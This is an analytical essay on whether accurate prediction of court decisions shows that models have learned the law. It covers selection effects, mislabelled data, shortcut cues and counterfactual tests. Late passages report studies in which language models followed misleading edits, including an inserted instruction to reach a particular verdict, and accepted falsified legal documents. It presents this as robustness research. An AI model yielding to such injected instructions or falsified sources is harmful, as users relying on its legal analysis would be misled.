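In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) tested how well a model could predict asylum decisions before a US immigration judge had heard anything. Using only what was known when the case opened, the model predicted the final outcome with 80 per cent accuracy. The judges who were most predictable at that stage held fewer hearing sessions before deciding. Dunn and colleagues suggest that these judges may rely on snap or predetermined judgments. The worry is that they decide by type of claimant, such as men from a particular country, before hearing the case.

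Conscientious judging could produce part of this early predictability. Under the Refugee Convention, a claimant needs a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as race, religion or political opinion, and whether a fear is well founded depends heavily on conditions in the country the claimant has fled. Suppose that 80 per cent of applicants from one country are in real danger because its army is attacking a minority, and 10 per cent of those from another are. If the two countries send equal numbers and judges assess every claim perfectly, a program that predicts success for everyone from the first country and failure for everyone from the second will be right 85 per cent of the time. Nationality predicts well in this example because it is correlated with danger, which is a legal factor.

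The program would still be wrong about the persecuted journalist from the safer country. A judge who reasoned as the program does would fail in the duty to examine her claim, even while agreeing with a perfect judge in 85 per cent of cases. Neither the accuracy of early predictions nor the applicants' nationality can show whether a judge is examining each claim or reasoning as the program does.

The finding about hearing sessions is more suggestive, but it also has a second explanation. Judges who refuse nearly everyone, or almost no one, are the easiest to predict. A judge may refuse nearly everyone out of prejudice, or because the court sends that judge the weakest claims, which also take less time to hear. Comparing judges who were assigned cases from the same pool would help to separate these possibilities. The Miami comparison held the court and the nationality fixed, and the gap between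 judges was still 83 points. Danger in Colombia may explain why Colombians as a group did better or worse than other applicants, but it cannot explain so large a gap between judges in the same court unless the court was assigning them Colombians with very different claims.

Chen and Eagel (2017), in *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, also found that the judge's past record contributed heavily to predictions. Slides on the same line of research, *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts*, describe a realistic test in which a model trained on all cases up to 31 December predicted those of the next twelve months. About a third of its predictive power came from the case, news events and the court. The rest came mostly from the judge's characteristics and recent trends in decisions, which the slides mark as "unfair", with a question mark.

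The question mark is fair, because a rising grant rate may mean that judges have become more generous or that more people are arriving from a war. The slides also report that 40 per cent of the model's errors involved Congolese applicants in a single New York court, and they list the dates of the Second Congo War, 1998 to 2003, alongside this figure. The model may have learned how Congolese applicants fared under one set of conditions and kept predicting the same outcomes after the conditions changed. It would then have been using nationality as a stand-in for danger, and it would have failed when the danger changed. But a war should have affected Congolese cases in every court, so something peculiar to that court probably contributed too.

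### The hungry judge

A pattern that looks non-legal can also have another explanation. A well-known example comes from a 2011 study by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole, by eight Israeli judges who took two meal breaks a day. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 per cent after a break. The study was popularly taken as proof that justice depends on what the judge had for breakfast, an old caricature of legal realism. In a model built on these records, a case's place in the queue would have predicted its result very well.

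The pattern was real, but hunger or fatigue explains it only if the cases heard before and after lunch were similar. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, writing in the same journal that year, reported that they were not. The parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners succeeded about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for those with lawyers. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the effect persisted when they took legal representation into account.

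Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation in 2016. Granting a request took longer on average than refusing it. A judge may sensibly put off a complicated case that would run into lunch and take a short one first. The last cases before each break will then be mostly refusals, even if the judge is never hungry and decides every case on its merits. Glöckner's simulations indicated that the original study had overestimated the effect, though they did not show that it was zero. Mahari and Lera cite the 2011 study as evidence that extraneous factors sway judges, and also cite Glöckner among the critics of earlier work.

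Both objections depend on the order of the cases, which was not random. If the clerks had shuffled the files each morning and the judges had taken them strictly in that order, cases before and after lunch would have been as comparable as Cole's claims and Dean's. Without random ordering, a model that uses the time of day may be detecting the effects of tired judges, absent lawyers or a sensible timetable. Its predictions would be equally accurate in all three situations until the prison service changed the schedule.

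## Past decisions as a record of the law: selection, error and change

Even if all the agency's officials applied one standard, so that it didn't matter whether Cole or Dean decided a claim, a model fitted to their decisions could still miss the law. Most disputes end without a decision, some decisions are wrong, and the law may have changed since. For any of these reasons, the fourth premise of the argument from accuracy, that past decisions are a fair record of the law, can be false without lowering the model's score.

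### Which disputes reach a judge

If a tenant leaves a flat spotless and the landlord knows it, the landlord will usually return the deposit. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, built a theory of litigation on this kind of observation. Their model places each dispute and the legal standard on the same line. If a landlord may keep a £1,500 deposit when the damage goes beyond normal wear, for example, the line runs from no damage to severe damage. Both sides know the standard, but each misjudges the damage a little. They go to a hearing only if there is no settlement that both would prefer to a hearing.

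In the table, a hearing costs each side £150 more than a settlement. The percentages come from an illustration by the law professors Klerman and Lee in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

| | Damage close to the standard | Damage far beyond the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's estimate of the tenant's chance | 50% | 2.2% |
| Landlord's estimate of the tenant's chance | 16% | 0.1% |
| What the tenant expects from a hearing | gain of £600 | loss of £117 |
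| What the landlord expects a hearing to cost | £390 | £152 |
| Result | hearing | settlement |

The two sides disagree about the damage by the same amount in both columns. When the damage is close to the standard, that disagreement changes who they think will win, and the tenant will not accept what the landlord is willing to pay. When the damage is far from the standard, the disagreement hardly matters, and both sides would agree to any payment up to £152. The disputes that reach a hearing therefore cluster around the standard. Priest and Klein predicted that if both sides have the same amount at stake and forecast well, plaintiffs will win about half of these cases, wherever the standard lies.

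Priest and Klein relied on graphs and informal argument. In *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, Lee and Klerman (2016) worked out mathematically which of Priest and Klein's claims hold in a generalised version of the model. According to Klerman and Lee's later review, a large body of evidence confirms that litigated disputes are not a random sample of all disputes, but the prediction of a 50 per cent win rate has only modest support. There is also some evidence that the side with more at stake wins more often. For example, a landlord with 400 flats may fight only the claims he expects to win and settle the rest, so that no other tenant can cite a ruling against him. The tribunal's records would then make the law look more favourable to landlords than it is.

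A model's accuracy can change with the selection of disputes that reach judgment, even if the model and the law stay the same. For example, a model might correctly predict all 800 clear cases and 60 per cent of the 200 close ones in a set of 1,000 deposit disputes. Its accuracy would be 92 per cent if courts decided all 1,000, but 60 per cent if the clear cases settled and courts decided only the close ones.

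| What happens to the disputes | Clear cases decided | Close cases decided | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them go to judgment | 800 | 200 | 92% |
| Most clear cases settle | 40 | 100 | 71% |
| Most close cases settle, and tenants win the clear ones by default because landlords don't reply | 800 | 20 | 99% |

If this model scored 71 per cent in one court and 99 per cent in another, the difference would come entirely from what the parties did before the hearing, though a developer might conclude that the model had learned the second court's law much better. Selection also removes the best-settled law from the record. If landlords always return deposits when a flat is spotless, no judgment will apply the rule that they must, and a model fitted to judgments may have no examples of it.

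How well a forecaster can do depends on how uncertain each case was. If plaintiffs win half the cases, each may have had an even chance, and nobody could expect to predict more than half correctly. But half may instead have been certain wins and the other half certain losses, and a good forecaster would get them all right. Stiglitz points out that earlier tests of Priest and Klein's theory used win rates, which cannot distinguish these situations. He instead used his model's forecasts for the Supreme Court's 2024 term. The forecast probabilities of reversal clustered a little above 50 per cent and averaged 65 per cent, and few cases were close to certain. He takes this as broad support for the theory, with a shift towards reversal because the justices prefer to hear cases they want to reverse.

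His own results suggest that the cases were less evenly balanced than that. If probabilities with the spread he describes were accurate, always picking the likelier side would be right about two thirds of the time, and the model would reach its actual score of 82 per cent by luck in roughly one term in a hundred. Its probabilities were probably too close to even, so that some cases it rated as close were not.

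### Settled and unpublished cases

*Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) explains that leaving settled cases out of the data makes the sample unrepresentative, but including them requires a label for what the court would have decided, which nobody knows. If a landlord pays £700 to end a claim for £1,500, neither "succeeds" nor "fails" is a correct label.

Bail records have the same defect. A court that keeps a defendant in jail until trial never finds out whether he would have returned for trial if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared several ways of labelling such cases for models that predict failure to appear. The choice of labelling method affected the results as much as the choice of model, and sometimes more. Every method depended on assumptions that nobody could check.

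Researchers never see many decisions because the court does not publish them. Suppose the housing tribunal decides 1,000 claims and allows 600. It publishes its reasons for all 400 refusals, since those tenants may appeal, but for only 100 of the successful claims, the ones that raised a new point. A program that always predicts refusal would be right in 80 per cent of the published cases but only 40 per cent of all cases.

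A developer who knew the publication rates could restore the correct proportions by counting each published success six times. But the 100 published successes are the unusual ones. The 500 ordinary successes would still be missing, so the model would still have little information about how a tenant normally wins.

### Agreeing with a mistake

Suppose a statute grants an allowance to anyone who cares for a disabled relative for at least 20 hours a week. The agency's manual tells officials to count only daytime hours, although the statute contains no such limit, and officials follow the manual for eight years. Of every 1,000 claimants, 500 reach 20 hours during the day, 200 reach 20 hours only if their nights count, and 300 fall short even with their nights included. The agency pays the first 500 and refuses the rest.

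A developer fits a model to these decisions, and it matches 95 per cent of them in each group. Then a woman who gets up four times a night to turn her husband in bed appeals against the refusal of her claim. The court rules that the statute covers all hours of care.

| | Agreement with the agency's decisions | Agreement with the law as the court states it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 95% | 77% |
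| A program that applies the statute correctly | 80% | 100% |

Before the appeal, a developer choosing between the two programs by test score would have picked the model, which scored 15 points higher. More data from the same eight years would only have taught it the manual more exactly. Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, describe the general problem: "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision."

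Random errors lower every model's score by about the same amount. If officials misread one form in 30, for example, no model can predict which. But a model can raise its score by repeating a systematic error, such as the one the manual produces every time. Bias can be systematic too. If officials refused men more readily than women who gave the same care, a model that knew each claimant's sex would score higher if it did the same.

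For eight years the model predicted exactly what the agency would do, as a follower of Holmes might point out, and a carer who could not afford to appeal needed to know that. But Holmes's prophecies were about courts, and the model would have given the wrong answer to a carer deciding whether to appeal. She could not have learned this from the record, because hardly anyone appealed. An unappealed refusal may be correct, or the claimant may have had no money or no lawyer.

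Steging and Zbiegień tested whether decisions at one level of a court can stand in for decisions at a higher level. At the European Court of Human Rights, seven-judge Chambers decide most cases, while a 17-judge Grand Chamber hears a few and can reverse a Chamber. The researchers fitted a language model to fair-trial cases decided before 2015 and tested it on later ones. They measured its accuracy with the Matthews coefficient, again scaled so that 100 is perfect.

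| Training cases | Score on 34 Grand Chamber cases | Score on 871 Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber cases, with their outcomes taken as correct | −4.7 | 14.4 |
| Grand Chamber cases only | 18.7 | 0.1 |

Each model had some success predicting the decisions of the body it was trained on, but none predicting the other's. But with only 34 Grand Chamber cases, random guessing would score above 17 or below −17 about a third of the time, so the first column is weak evidence. The Grand Chamber also takes unusual cases with much longer statements of facts, which the researchers had to shorten to fit the model, so its cases may be harder to predict even if both bodies apply the same law.

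The study gives better evidence that it matters how researchers treat uncertain outcomes. Steging and Zbiegień tried nine ways of labelling the Chamber cases, such as using the judges' individual votes or keeping only unanimous rulings. For one ordinary case, the average predicted probability of a violation ranged from 0.02 to 0.93, depending only on the labelling method. Most researchers use the Chamber's ruling unchanged, so they never see this variation.

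### Testing on later years

A record can also be out of date. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning*, studied the effect of time on the same court's fair-trial cases. They used each year in turn as the test year and trained two versions of each model, one only on cases from before that year and the other on the same number of cases chosen at random from before and after it. The table gives the average scores on the same scale as before.

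| Model | All test years, 1979–2022: random cases | Past cases only | Test years 2000–2022: random cases | Past cases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 19.6 | 18.6 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 16.4 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 32.1 |
| Random forest | 21.1 | 13.4 | 33.4 | 30.2 |
| BERT | 21.8 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |

Steging and colleagues conclude that predicting decisions is harder when models train only on earlier cases, and they recommend splitting data by date. Over the whole period, three of the four models did worse this way, and BERT lost more than half its score. Since 2000 the average difference has been less than half a point. For the early test years, models had few earlier cases to train on, and scores varied widely.

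They also varied how far back the training cases went, from five years to 35, and the scores changed little. They suggest that the court's interpretation of the right to a fair trial stayed stable enough for prediction. That is possible, but a model that relied on the type of complaint or the country concerned would score just as steadily even if the doctrine had changed, as long as those features still predicted the outcomes.

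A model's accuracy can also fall without any change in the law. In the data that Steging and Zbiegień used, the Chambers found a violation in 87 per cent of fair-trial cases before 2015 and in 70 per cent from 2015 onwards. The accuracy of a program that always predicted "violation" would have fallen by 17 percentage points. The rate of violations may have dropped because the judges became stricter with applicants, or because the court changed which complaints it took to judgment.

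An overruling avoids much of this confusion because it changes one rule on a known date. Suppose the 90-day limit for claiming back a deposit has always run from the day the tenant moves out. The highest court then overrules its earlier decision and holds that the limit runs from the day the landlord refuses to pay. The judges and the pending cases stay the same, but the correct answers to some of those cases change. Someone who had learned the law would change only those answers, while a model fitted to the old pattern would get every affected claim wrong, like the date program after an amendment.

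If the ruling affects few claims, the drop in the overall score could look like an ordinary bad year, so a researcher has to score the affected claims separately. The best claims to use are those that tenants had already filed when the court ruled. Once landlords and tenants know the new rule, they will settle the claims that it makes clear, and the record will no longer include the claims that would have shown the model's errors.

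Predicting the overruling itself is a different task. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court rejected the doctrine of *Plessy v. Ferguson* that states could segregate people by race if they provided equal facilities. Stiglitz writes that a predictive model would probably have forecast defeat for the families who sued, and that even their lawyer, Thurgood Marshall, doubted that a majority would overrule *Plessy*. That mistake would not have shown ignorance of the law as it stood in 1953, but a model that still predicted victory for segregated schools in 1955 would have failed to learn the law.

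Stiglitz worries that accurate forecasts will make such cases rarer. If a model predicts that people will lose, they may settle or never sue, and courts will have fewer chances to reconsider old rules. He adds that courts would then publish fewer opinions explaining how the law applies to new situations, which would leave models with poorer data to learn from.

### Predictability as a measure of clear law

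Despite these faults in the record, Stiglitz makes a strong case that accuracy reveals something about the law. Legal philosophers as different as Hart, Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz agree that law should guide conduct. It can do this only if people can tell in advance how it will apply to them. Stiglitz therefore proposes that the accuracy of a good model measures how well an area of law guides conduct. Where the model often fails, judges may be using discretion that no rule controls.

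On this measure the Supreme Court does well overall. The cases it hears are probably among the least predictable in the legal system, because the parties and the lower courts have settled the clear ones. Stiglitz argues that if a model can forecast more than 80 per cent of these cases, the law as a whole plausibly gives people adequate guidance. He also finds large differences between areas of law. The model was right in 92 per cent of 12 cases on judicial power, which concern matters such as who may sue and which court may hear a claim, and in 60 per cent of ten cases on criminal procedure.

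That is 11 out of 12 cases, compared with 6 out of 10. If both areas were equally predictable, a gap this large in the same direction would occur about one time in ten. The areas also had different base rates, which can be calculated from Stiglitz's precision and recall figures. The table also includes economic cases, the largest group.

| Area | Cases | Model right | Always "reverse" right |
|---|---|---|---|
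| Judicial power | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Economic activity | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Criminal procedure | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The model did no better than the constant rule in criminal procedure or economic cases, and better by two cases in judicial power. Part of the gap between the areas therefore comes from how often the Court reversed in each, which has no obvious connection with how clear the law is.

Stiglitz concedes two other explanations. One is that the model may be worse at some subjects, just as language models are worse at writing code in less popular programming languages because they have seen fewer examples. He thinks this unlikely for large models, whose training text covers nearly every area of law, and suggests using a larger set of cases to check whether the model's probabilities are reliable in each area.

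The other explanation is selection. People facing prison will pursue appeals that a company would drop, because any chance of freedom is worth taking. Criminal appeals may therefore raise even the smallest ambiguities, though criminal law may be no vaguer than other law. Stiglitz replies that society should demand more predictability where the stakes are higher. He observes that it matters who owns the mineral rights under a farm in Pennsylvania, but not yet who owns them on Mars. This is a reason to want clearer criminal law, but it does not answer the objection that the figures may not measure how clear the law is.

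A measure of guidance should also use only what people could have known when they acted. A police officer deciding whether to search a car, for example, needs guidance before the search. Stiglitz's model does better than always predicting "reverse" only by using the justices' questions at oral argument, which come long afterwards.

Ideology can also make outcomes predictable when the law is unclear. Suppose the Constitution forbids "unreasonable" searches, no precedent explains the word, and six of the nine justices uphold every search on principle. A model will predict every outcome correctly, and the area will score as clear law on Stiglitz's measure. A police officer can plan with confidence, but only by relying on how the justices vote. If two of the six retire, the predicted outcomes may reverse even though the wording of the law is the same. The June cases that Stiglitz's model predicted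 so well may be of this kind. High accuracy in an area may therefore reflect clear rules or a stable majority, and the measure does not distinguish them.

### What a prediction tells a judge

According to a talk by Prakken, a Dutch judge said in 2018 that judges would soon have to explain why they departed from an algorithm's prediction. Such a requirement assumes that the predicted outcome is the normal one, which most competent judges would reach. Bex and Prakken deny that a good test score supports this assumption.

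Suppose a program predicts that a tenant will win, and 85 per cent of its predictions on past cases were correct. That figure applies to future cases in general only if judges keep deciding on the same grounds, the mix of cases stays the same, and the program was right for the right reasons. Even then, the figure describes a large group of cases, and treating it as the tenant's chance of winning assumes that nothing else about her case matters.

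Prakken gives the example of Claudia, an Italian. If 98 per cent of Italians eat pasta every week, it is reasonable to bet that Claudia does, unless we know that she is allergic to it. A judge always has such specific information about a case, because she has read the file. Suppose 70 of every 100 cases are clear and the program always gets them right, while the other 30 are hard and it gets half of them right. Its accuracy is 85 per cent, but no single case has an 85 per cent chance of ending as predicted. The judge doesn't need the program in a clear case, and in a hard one it is no better than a coin toss. To find out which kind of case she has, she must study it as she would have done without the program.

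Bex and Prakken argue that attaching a separate probability to each case, as some programs do, does not solve the problem, because a program can give a wrong prediction a high probability, and its probabilities may be too high or too low merely because that improves its overall score. They also reject a comparison with medicine, where doctors may have to consult software that recognises skin cancer better than they do. The doctor and the software are attempting the same task, and a laboratory can examine the cells to establish which was right, whereas a legal predictor and a judge are attempting different tasks.

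Prakken concludes that these predictions give judges no useful information, but the argument shows only that 85 per cent is not the probability for the case in hand. Evidence can be useful without settling that probability. If a judge is about to dismiss a claim and learns that a usually reliable program predicts it will succeed, she has some reason to read the file again. Bex and Prakken's better objection is the practical one that nobody knows how much weight she should give the prediction, and that if her court expects her to consult it, she may feel pressure to agree and think less carefully.

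In *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Bex and Prakken consider whether judges might make fewer mistakes in the long run if they always followed the predictions. One reason they might is that people make random errors. If tired or hurried judges decide 10 per cent of claims wrongly, and their errors follow no pattern, a model fitted to thousands of their decisions may apply the underlying rule more consistently than they do. But following predictions corrects only random errors. If the officials in the carers' agency had followed the model, they would have repeated the manual's mistake indefinitely, and the model's accuracy would have risen to 100 per cent because every official would have done what it predicted.

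Even if researchers proved that following predictions reduces errors, Bex and Prakken think a legal system would still have to choose between reducing errors overall and considering each case individually. A bank that lends money wants to limit its losses over thousands of loans, so it can sensibly ignore what is special about one customer, although the customer wants the bank to consider it. Most legal procedures give each party a right to have the particular case considered, and a judge who always followed a program's predictions would probably break those rules. If a legal system decided that fewer errors overall mattered more, Bex and Prakken see no objection in principle to using predictions. They add that it would be hard to find out whether a program reduces errors, because researchers would need a way to identify mistakes that did not depend on the past decisions.

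Bex and Prakken argue that any useful information these programs offer is in their explanations. If a program argues that a claim is in time because the landlord refused payment only last month, a judge can check that argument against the statute, and its merit is the same as if it had come from a law journal. On their view, she should ignore the fact that a program with a high score predicted the result. A program can give such reasons only if it works with legal factors. Some older programs for American trade-secret cases do, and they reached accuracies of up to 92 per cent while producing arguments of the kind lawyers use.

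A high score does not guarantee that the explanations are sound, so Bex and Prakken want legal experts to rate the explanations and trials to test whether they help the people who decide cases. Prakken cites a 1991 Dutch study of a program that helped civil servants apply the rules on welfare benefits. Errors appeared in 34 of 50 cases before the agency introduced the program and in 18 of 50 afterwards. The study had no control group, so other changes in the office may have contributed to the drop. But the researchers counted errors in the decisions, rather than how often the program agreed with officials' past decisions.

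## Tests that separate legal from non-legal regularity

The Dutch researchers could count errors because they had the welfare rules and could check each decision against them. To tell whether a model has learned the legal rule or a stand-in for it, an evaluator also needs a standard other than past outcomes. Researchers have used passages that lawyers marked as relevant, cases edited so that the correct answer is known, and grades for written reasoning, but a model can pass any one of these tests without having learned the law.

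### Looking where a lawyer looks

Software can estimate how much each word in a case pushed a model towards its prediction. For the prisoner in the overcrowded cell, a lawyer would expect the paragraph on floor space to matter most.

T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found that a neural network relied on paragraph numbers and standard wording. They trained it on the facts sections of the Court's cases to predict whether the Court had found any violation. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were labelled "no violation" only because the Court had declared them inadmissible, for instance because the applicant had missed a deadline. In those decisions, the facts section opens with a standard sentence about the applicant's nationality and lawyer, and its paragraph numbers start low because no section on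 procedure comes before it. When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, the model's macro-F1 fell from 81 to 51. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a case that the state had lost flipped the prediction.

To find other cues of this kind, the team fitted very small decision trees to single words, noted which words the trees used, deleted them and fitted new trees. A team member who is an expert on the Strasbourg court then sorted the words into legally relevant and spurious. The spurious list for this task included "national", "lawyer" and "practising". The team then retrained the model alongside a second network, which was trained to predict the defendant country, the length of the text and the spurious words it contained from the model's internal representation. Training rewarded the model for predicting outcomes and penalised it whenever the second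 network succeeded.

The effect was measured by comparing the paragraphs the model weighted most heavily with those an expert had marked. If the expert marked five paragraphs, the score is the share of the model's top five that the expert also marked.

| What the model predicts | Agreement with expert: random choice | Original model | After removing the cues | Macro-F1, original | Macro-F1, after |
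|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.2 | 29.7 | 34.5 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
| Articles the applicant invoked | 36.7 | 39.1 | 44.8 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 46.0 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Articles violated, given those invoked | 36.7 | 41.4 | 44.9 | 68.2 | 69.3 |

The original model reached a macro-F1 of 81 but picked the expert's paragraphs barely more often than chance. Removing the cues raised agreement with the expert by four to six points but changed macro-F1 by less than two, so the improvement would hardly have been noticeable from the prediction scores alone. The gain in agreement is modest, since the standard errors are about three points and most of the paragraphs the improved model favoured were still not the expert's. The highest achievable agreement is unknown because no one has measured how often two experts would mark the same paragraphs. The expert's classification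 of words is also debatable. For example, she classed "religious" as spurious because she took "freedom" to be the legally relevant word in "religious freedom".

High agreement would show that a model draws on the right material, but not how it uses that material. A model could rely heavily on the paragraph about floor space and predict a violation whenever the text mentions square metres, whether the cell had two of them or ten. Bench-Capon's nets also relied on legally relevant facts.

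Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, compared how models and judges use earlier cases. A model's only precedents are its training cases. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training case had slightly more weight, without retraining the model. They then checked whether the influential cases were the ones a Strasbourg judge would have treated as precedents. A judge applies a precedent by reaching the same outcome, and distinguishes one by explaining why the current case, though similar, should end differently.

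The correlations were weak. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the highest was 0.18, for earlier cases on the same articles in which the applicant had also won. For those in which the applicant had also lost, the same model had a correlation of 0.03. For distinguished cases, the correlations were close to zero and often slightly negative. Models that predicted better did not show closer agreement. The model with the highest F1, 0.68, had an overall correlation of 0.085, while the model with the lowest, 0.64, had 0.137.

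Some of this weakness arises because judges cite so few cases. If a judge cites four of 8,000 earlier cases, the rank correlation between citation and influence on the model cannot exceed about 0.04, even if those four influenced the model most. The correlations for cases that judges actually cited, none above 0.013, are therefore weaker evidence against the model than they seem. The gap between winning and losing precedents is harder to explain this way. There were five times as many winning precedents, which could account for a gap of about two to one, but the actual gap was nearly seven to one.

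A model could also do well on applied precedents without having learned any law. The nearest-neighbour program of 1974, which predicts whatever happened in the most similar past cases, would rely almost entirely on similar cases with the same outcome. Distinguishing precedents is the better test because the model must identify the difference that matters. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, adds that the study does not explain real predictions, since its models used facts written after the decision. This objection is especially strong here because, as T.Y.S.S and colleagues note, the Court sometimes highlights facts to document a case's resemblance to a precedent, so the input may already reveal the choice of precedent.

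### Changing one fact

The date program, the lawyer program and the judge program made the same prediction for the tenant who filed on day 97, and their predictions differed only when the facts changed. In a counterfactual test, the evaluator systematically changes one fact at a time and checks whether the prediction changes as the law requires. If the fact is legally irrelevant, the prediction should stay the same.

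Chen and colleagues' 2022 study, which listed 25 patterns a model might learn, also tested whether irrelevant changes to Strasbourg cases altered a model's predictions. They hid one word or mark at a time, choosing items that legal experts thought could not affect the result, such as a comma, an article before a noun or a paragraph number. Hiding one function word changed only 0.22 per cent of the predictions of Legal-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal text. But they report that irrelevant changes could eventually alter at least 14.4 per cent of its judgments, presumably because a long text offers hundreds of words to hide. The items that mattered most to its predictions were mainly punctuation marks and function words.

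A program that always answers "violation" would pass a counterfactual test that changes only legally irrelevant facts. A full test also changes a fact that matters, which is harder because someone has to write the new case.

*PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) did so on a large scale, with 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases covering 261 charges. In each pair, the facts of one case establish the charge, while the other case differs in a single decisive condition, such as the defendant's conduct or culpability, and is otherwise as similar as possible. A language model wrote the changed versions, and criminal lawyers inspected a sample. Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3-8B, on 9,181 of the pairs raised its macro-F1 on 1,150 new pairs from 71 to about 99. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the model responds to the conditions of criminal liability.

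They also tested it on 200 cases from a different collection, each in four versions. The first gave the full facts, and the second gave a shorter account that still supported the charge. The third left out decisive support for the charge, and the fourth contained only the accusation. A model should find the charge established in the first two versions and reject it in the other two.

| Model | Finds the charge established when support is insufficient | Rejects the charge when support is sufficient | Accuracy |
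|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 63.0% | 3.3% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the pairs | 96.5% | 1.5% | 51.0% |
| Adjusted by the researchers' own method | 49.5% | 13.8% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned model did no better than a program that always convicts, which would score 50 per cent. Its 96.5 per cent implies that it convicted on at least 93 per cent of the bare accusations.

A model would produce both results if it simply convicted unless the text stated a fact that defeats the charge. It would get every matched pair right, because the changed member always contains such a fact, and it would convict on a bare accusation, which contains none. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the model learned a shortcut specific to how they built the pairs. A language model had rewritten one member of each pair, which can leave traces in the style. Under either explanation, the model passed the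 counterfactual test because the same procedure produced its training data and the test. Evaluators should therefore use more than one method of making test cases and keep those methods from whoever trains the model.

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, by making legally relevant and irrelevant edits to short Chinese criminal cases. The model had to name the articles of law that apply. When an edit should have changed the answer, for example by altering the defendant's intent or the sum stolen, the model changed it about 74 per cent of the time. When an edit should have made no difference, the model kept its answer only 6 per cent of the time. Because it changed its answer after nearly every irrelevant edit, the 74 per cent figure is little evidence that it can tell which facts matter legally.

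The 6 per cent comes from irrelevant edits designed to mislead the model, such as an invented authority, a similar but inapplicable statute or an instruction to reach a particular verdict. Any difference in the list of articles counted as a change. Changing the defendant's name would probably have affected the model much less. The researchers also built a system that translates each statute into formal conditions and uses a logic solver to check whether the facts meet them. This system raised the two figures to 84 and 26 per cent, but it was still easily misled, probably because it relied on a language model to extract the facts.

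### Changing the law

Unlike the date program, a language model can read an amended statute, so evaluators can test whether it uses the new law.

To have learned the law, a model must be able to tell which law is no longer in force. For *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later case expressly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later opinion and asked which case it had overruled. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the complete answer in 73 per cent of cases and GPT-5 in 71 per cent. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

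Such a test can easily mislead. For opinions since 1954, GPT-5 was right 82 per cent of the time, but for those from before 1882 it was right in only six of 17. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to archaic language, which models have seen less of. Memory may also have helped with the modern cases, since textbooks discuss famous overrulings at length. When the researchers asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models scored 100 per cent, but they could have done so from the dates alone. Gemini's results also depended on the form of the question. It could name the overruled case 73 per cent of the time, but when asked to confirm the same fact it answered yes only 42 per cent of the time, and mostly answered "unknown".

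A model must be able to name an overruled case and also stop relying on it. Questions that only ask for the name don't check whether it has stopped. The test described earlier, in which the highest court changes the starting point of the 90-day limit and the outcomes of only some claims should change, would check this directly.

Altering the law in the prompt raises a further difficulty, because models may simply accept the altered text. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how acts of European Union law affect one another, for example when one repeals another or extends its validity. They tested models first with the relevant documents, then with versions in which they had falsified dates, exceptions or the relations between provisions. Although the prompt allowed the models to discount material that seemed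 wrong, they tended to follow the falsified documents over what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more than smaller ones.

Molfetta and colleagues count this as a failure, and it is one for a lawyer relying on a search tool. But in a test of changed law, the model is supposed to follow the altered legal text. If an evaluator writes "the deadline is now 120 days", the model should accept a claim filed on day 97. The two cases differ in whether the source has authority to change the law. A fair test presents the same change once as an enactment and once as one party's assertion, and the model should follow only the enactment.

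### Grading the reasons

When a model writes out its reasoning, evaluators can grade that reasoning as well as the verdict. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* does this for GPT-5.4 on recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. The Court decides these cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. The model received the facts and the relevant national law in three settings: with little guidance, with an expert's description of the four steps, or with the Court's own guide to the article on freedom of expression.

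Three senior law students graded the answers for 22 cases, using the Court's reasoning as a reference. They recorded whether each step was present and rated its comprehensiveness from 1 to 5. Three language models graded the answers by the same criteria.

| Guidance given to GPT-5.4 | Steps present (students) | Comprehensiveness (students) | Comprehensiveness (model graders) | Verdicts matching the Court |
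|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Expert's four steps | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |

The Court had found a violation in 77 per cent of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have been as accurate as the two guided settings. The unguided setting got one more case right. The best reasoning therefore came with no gain in accuracy. Across the 60 graded answers, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct verdict was 0.08. The study concludes that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of reasoning.

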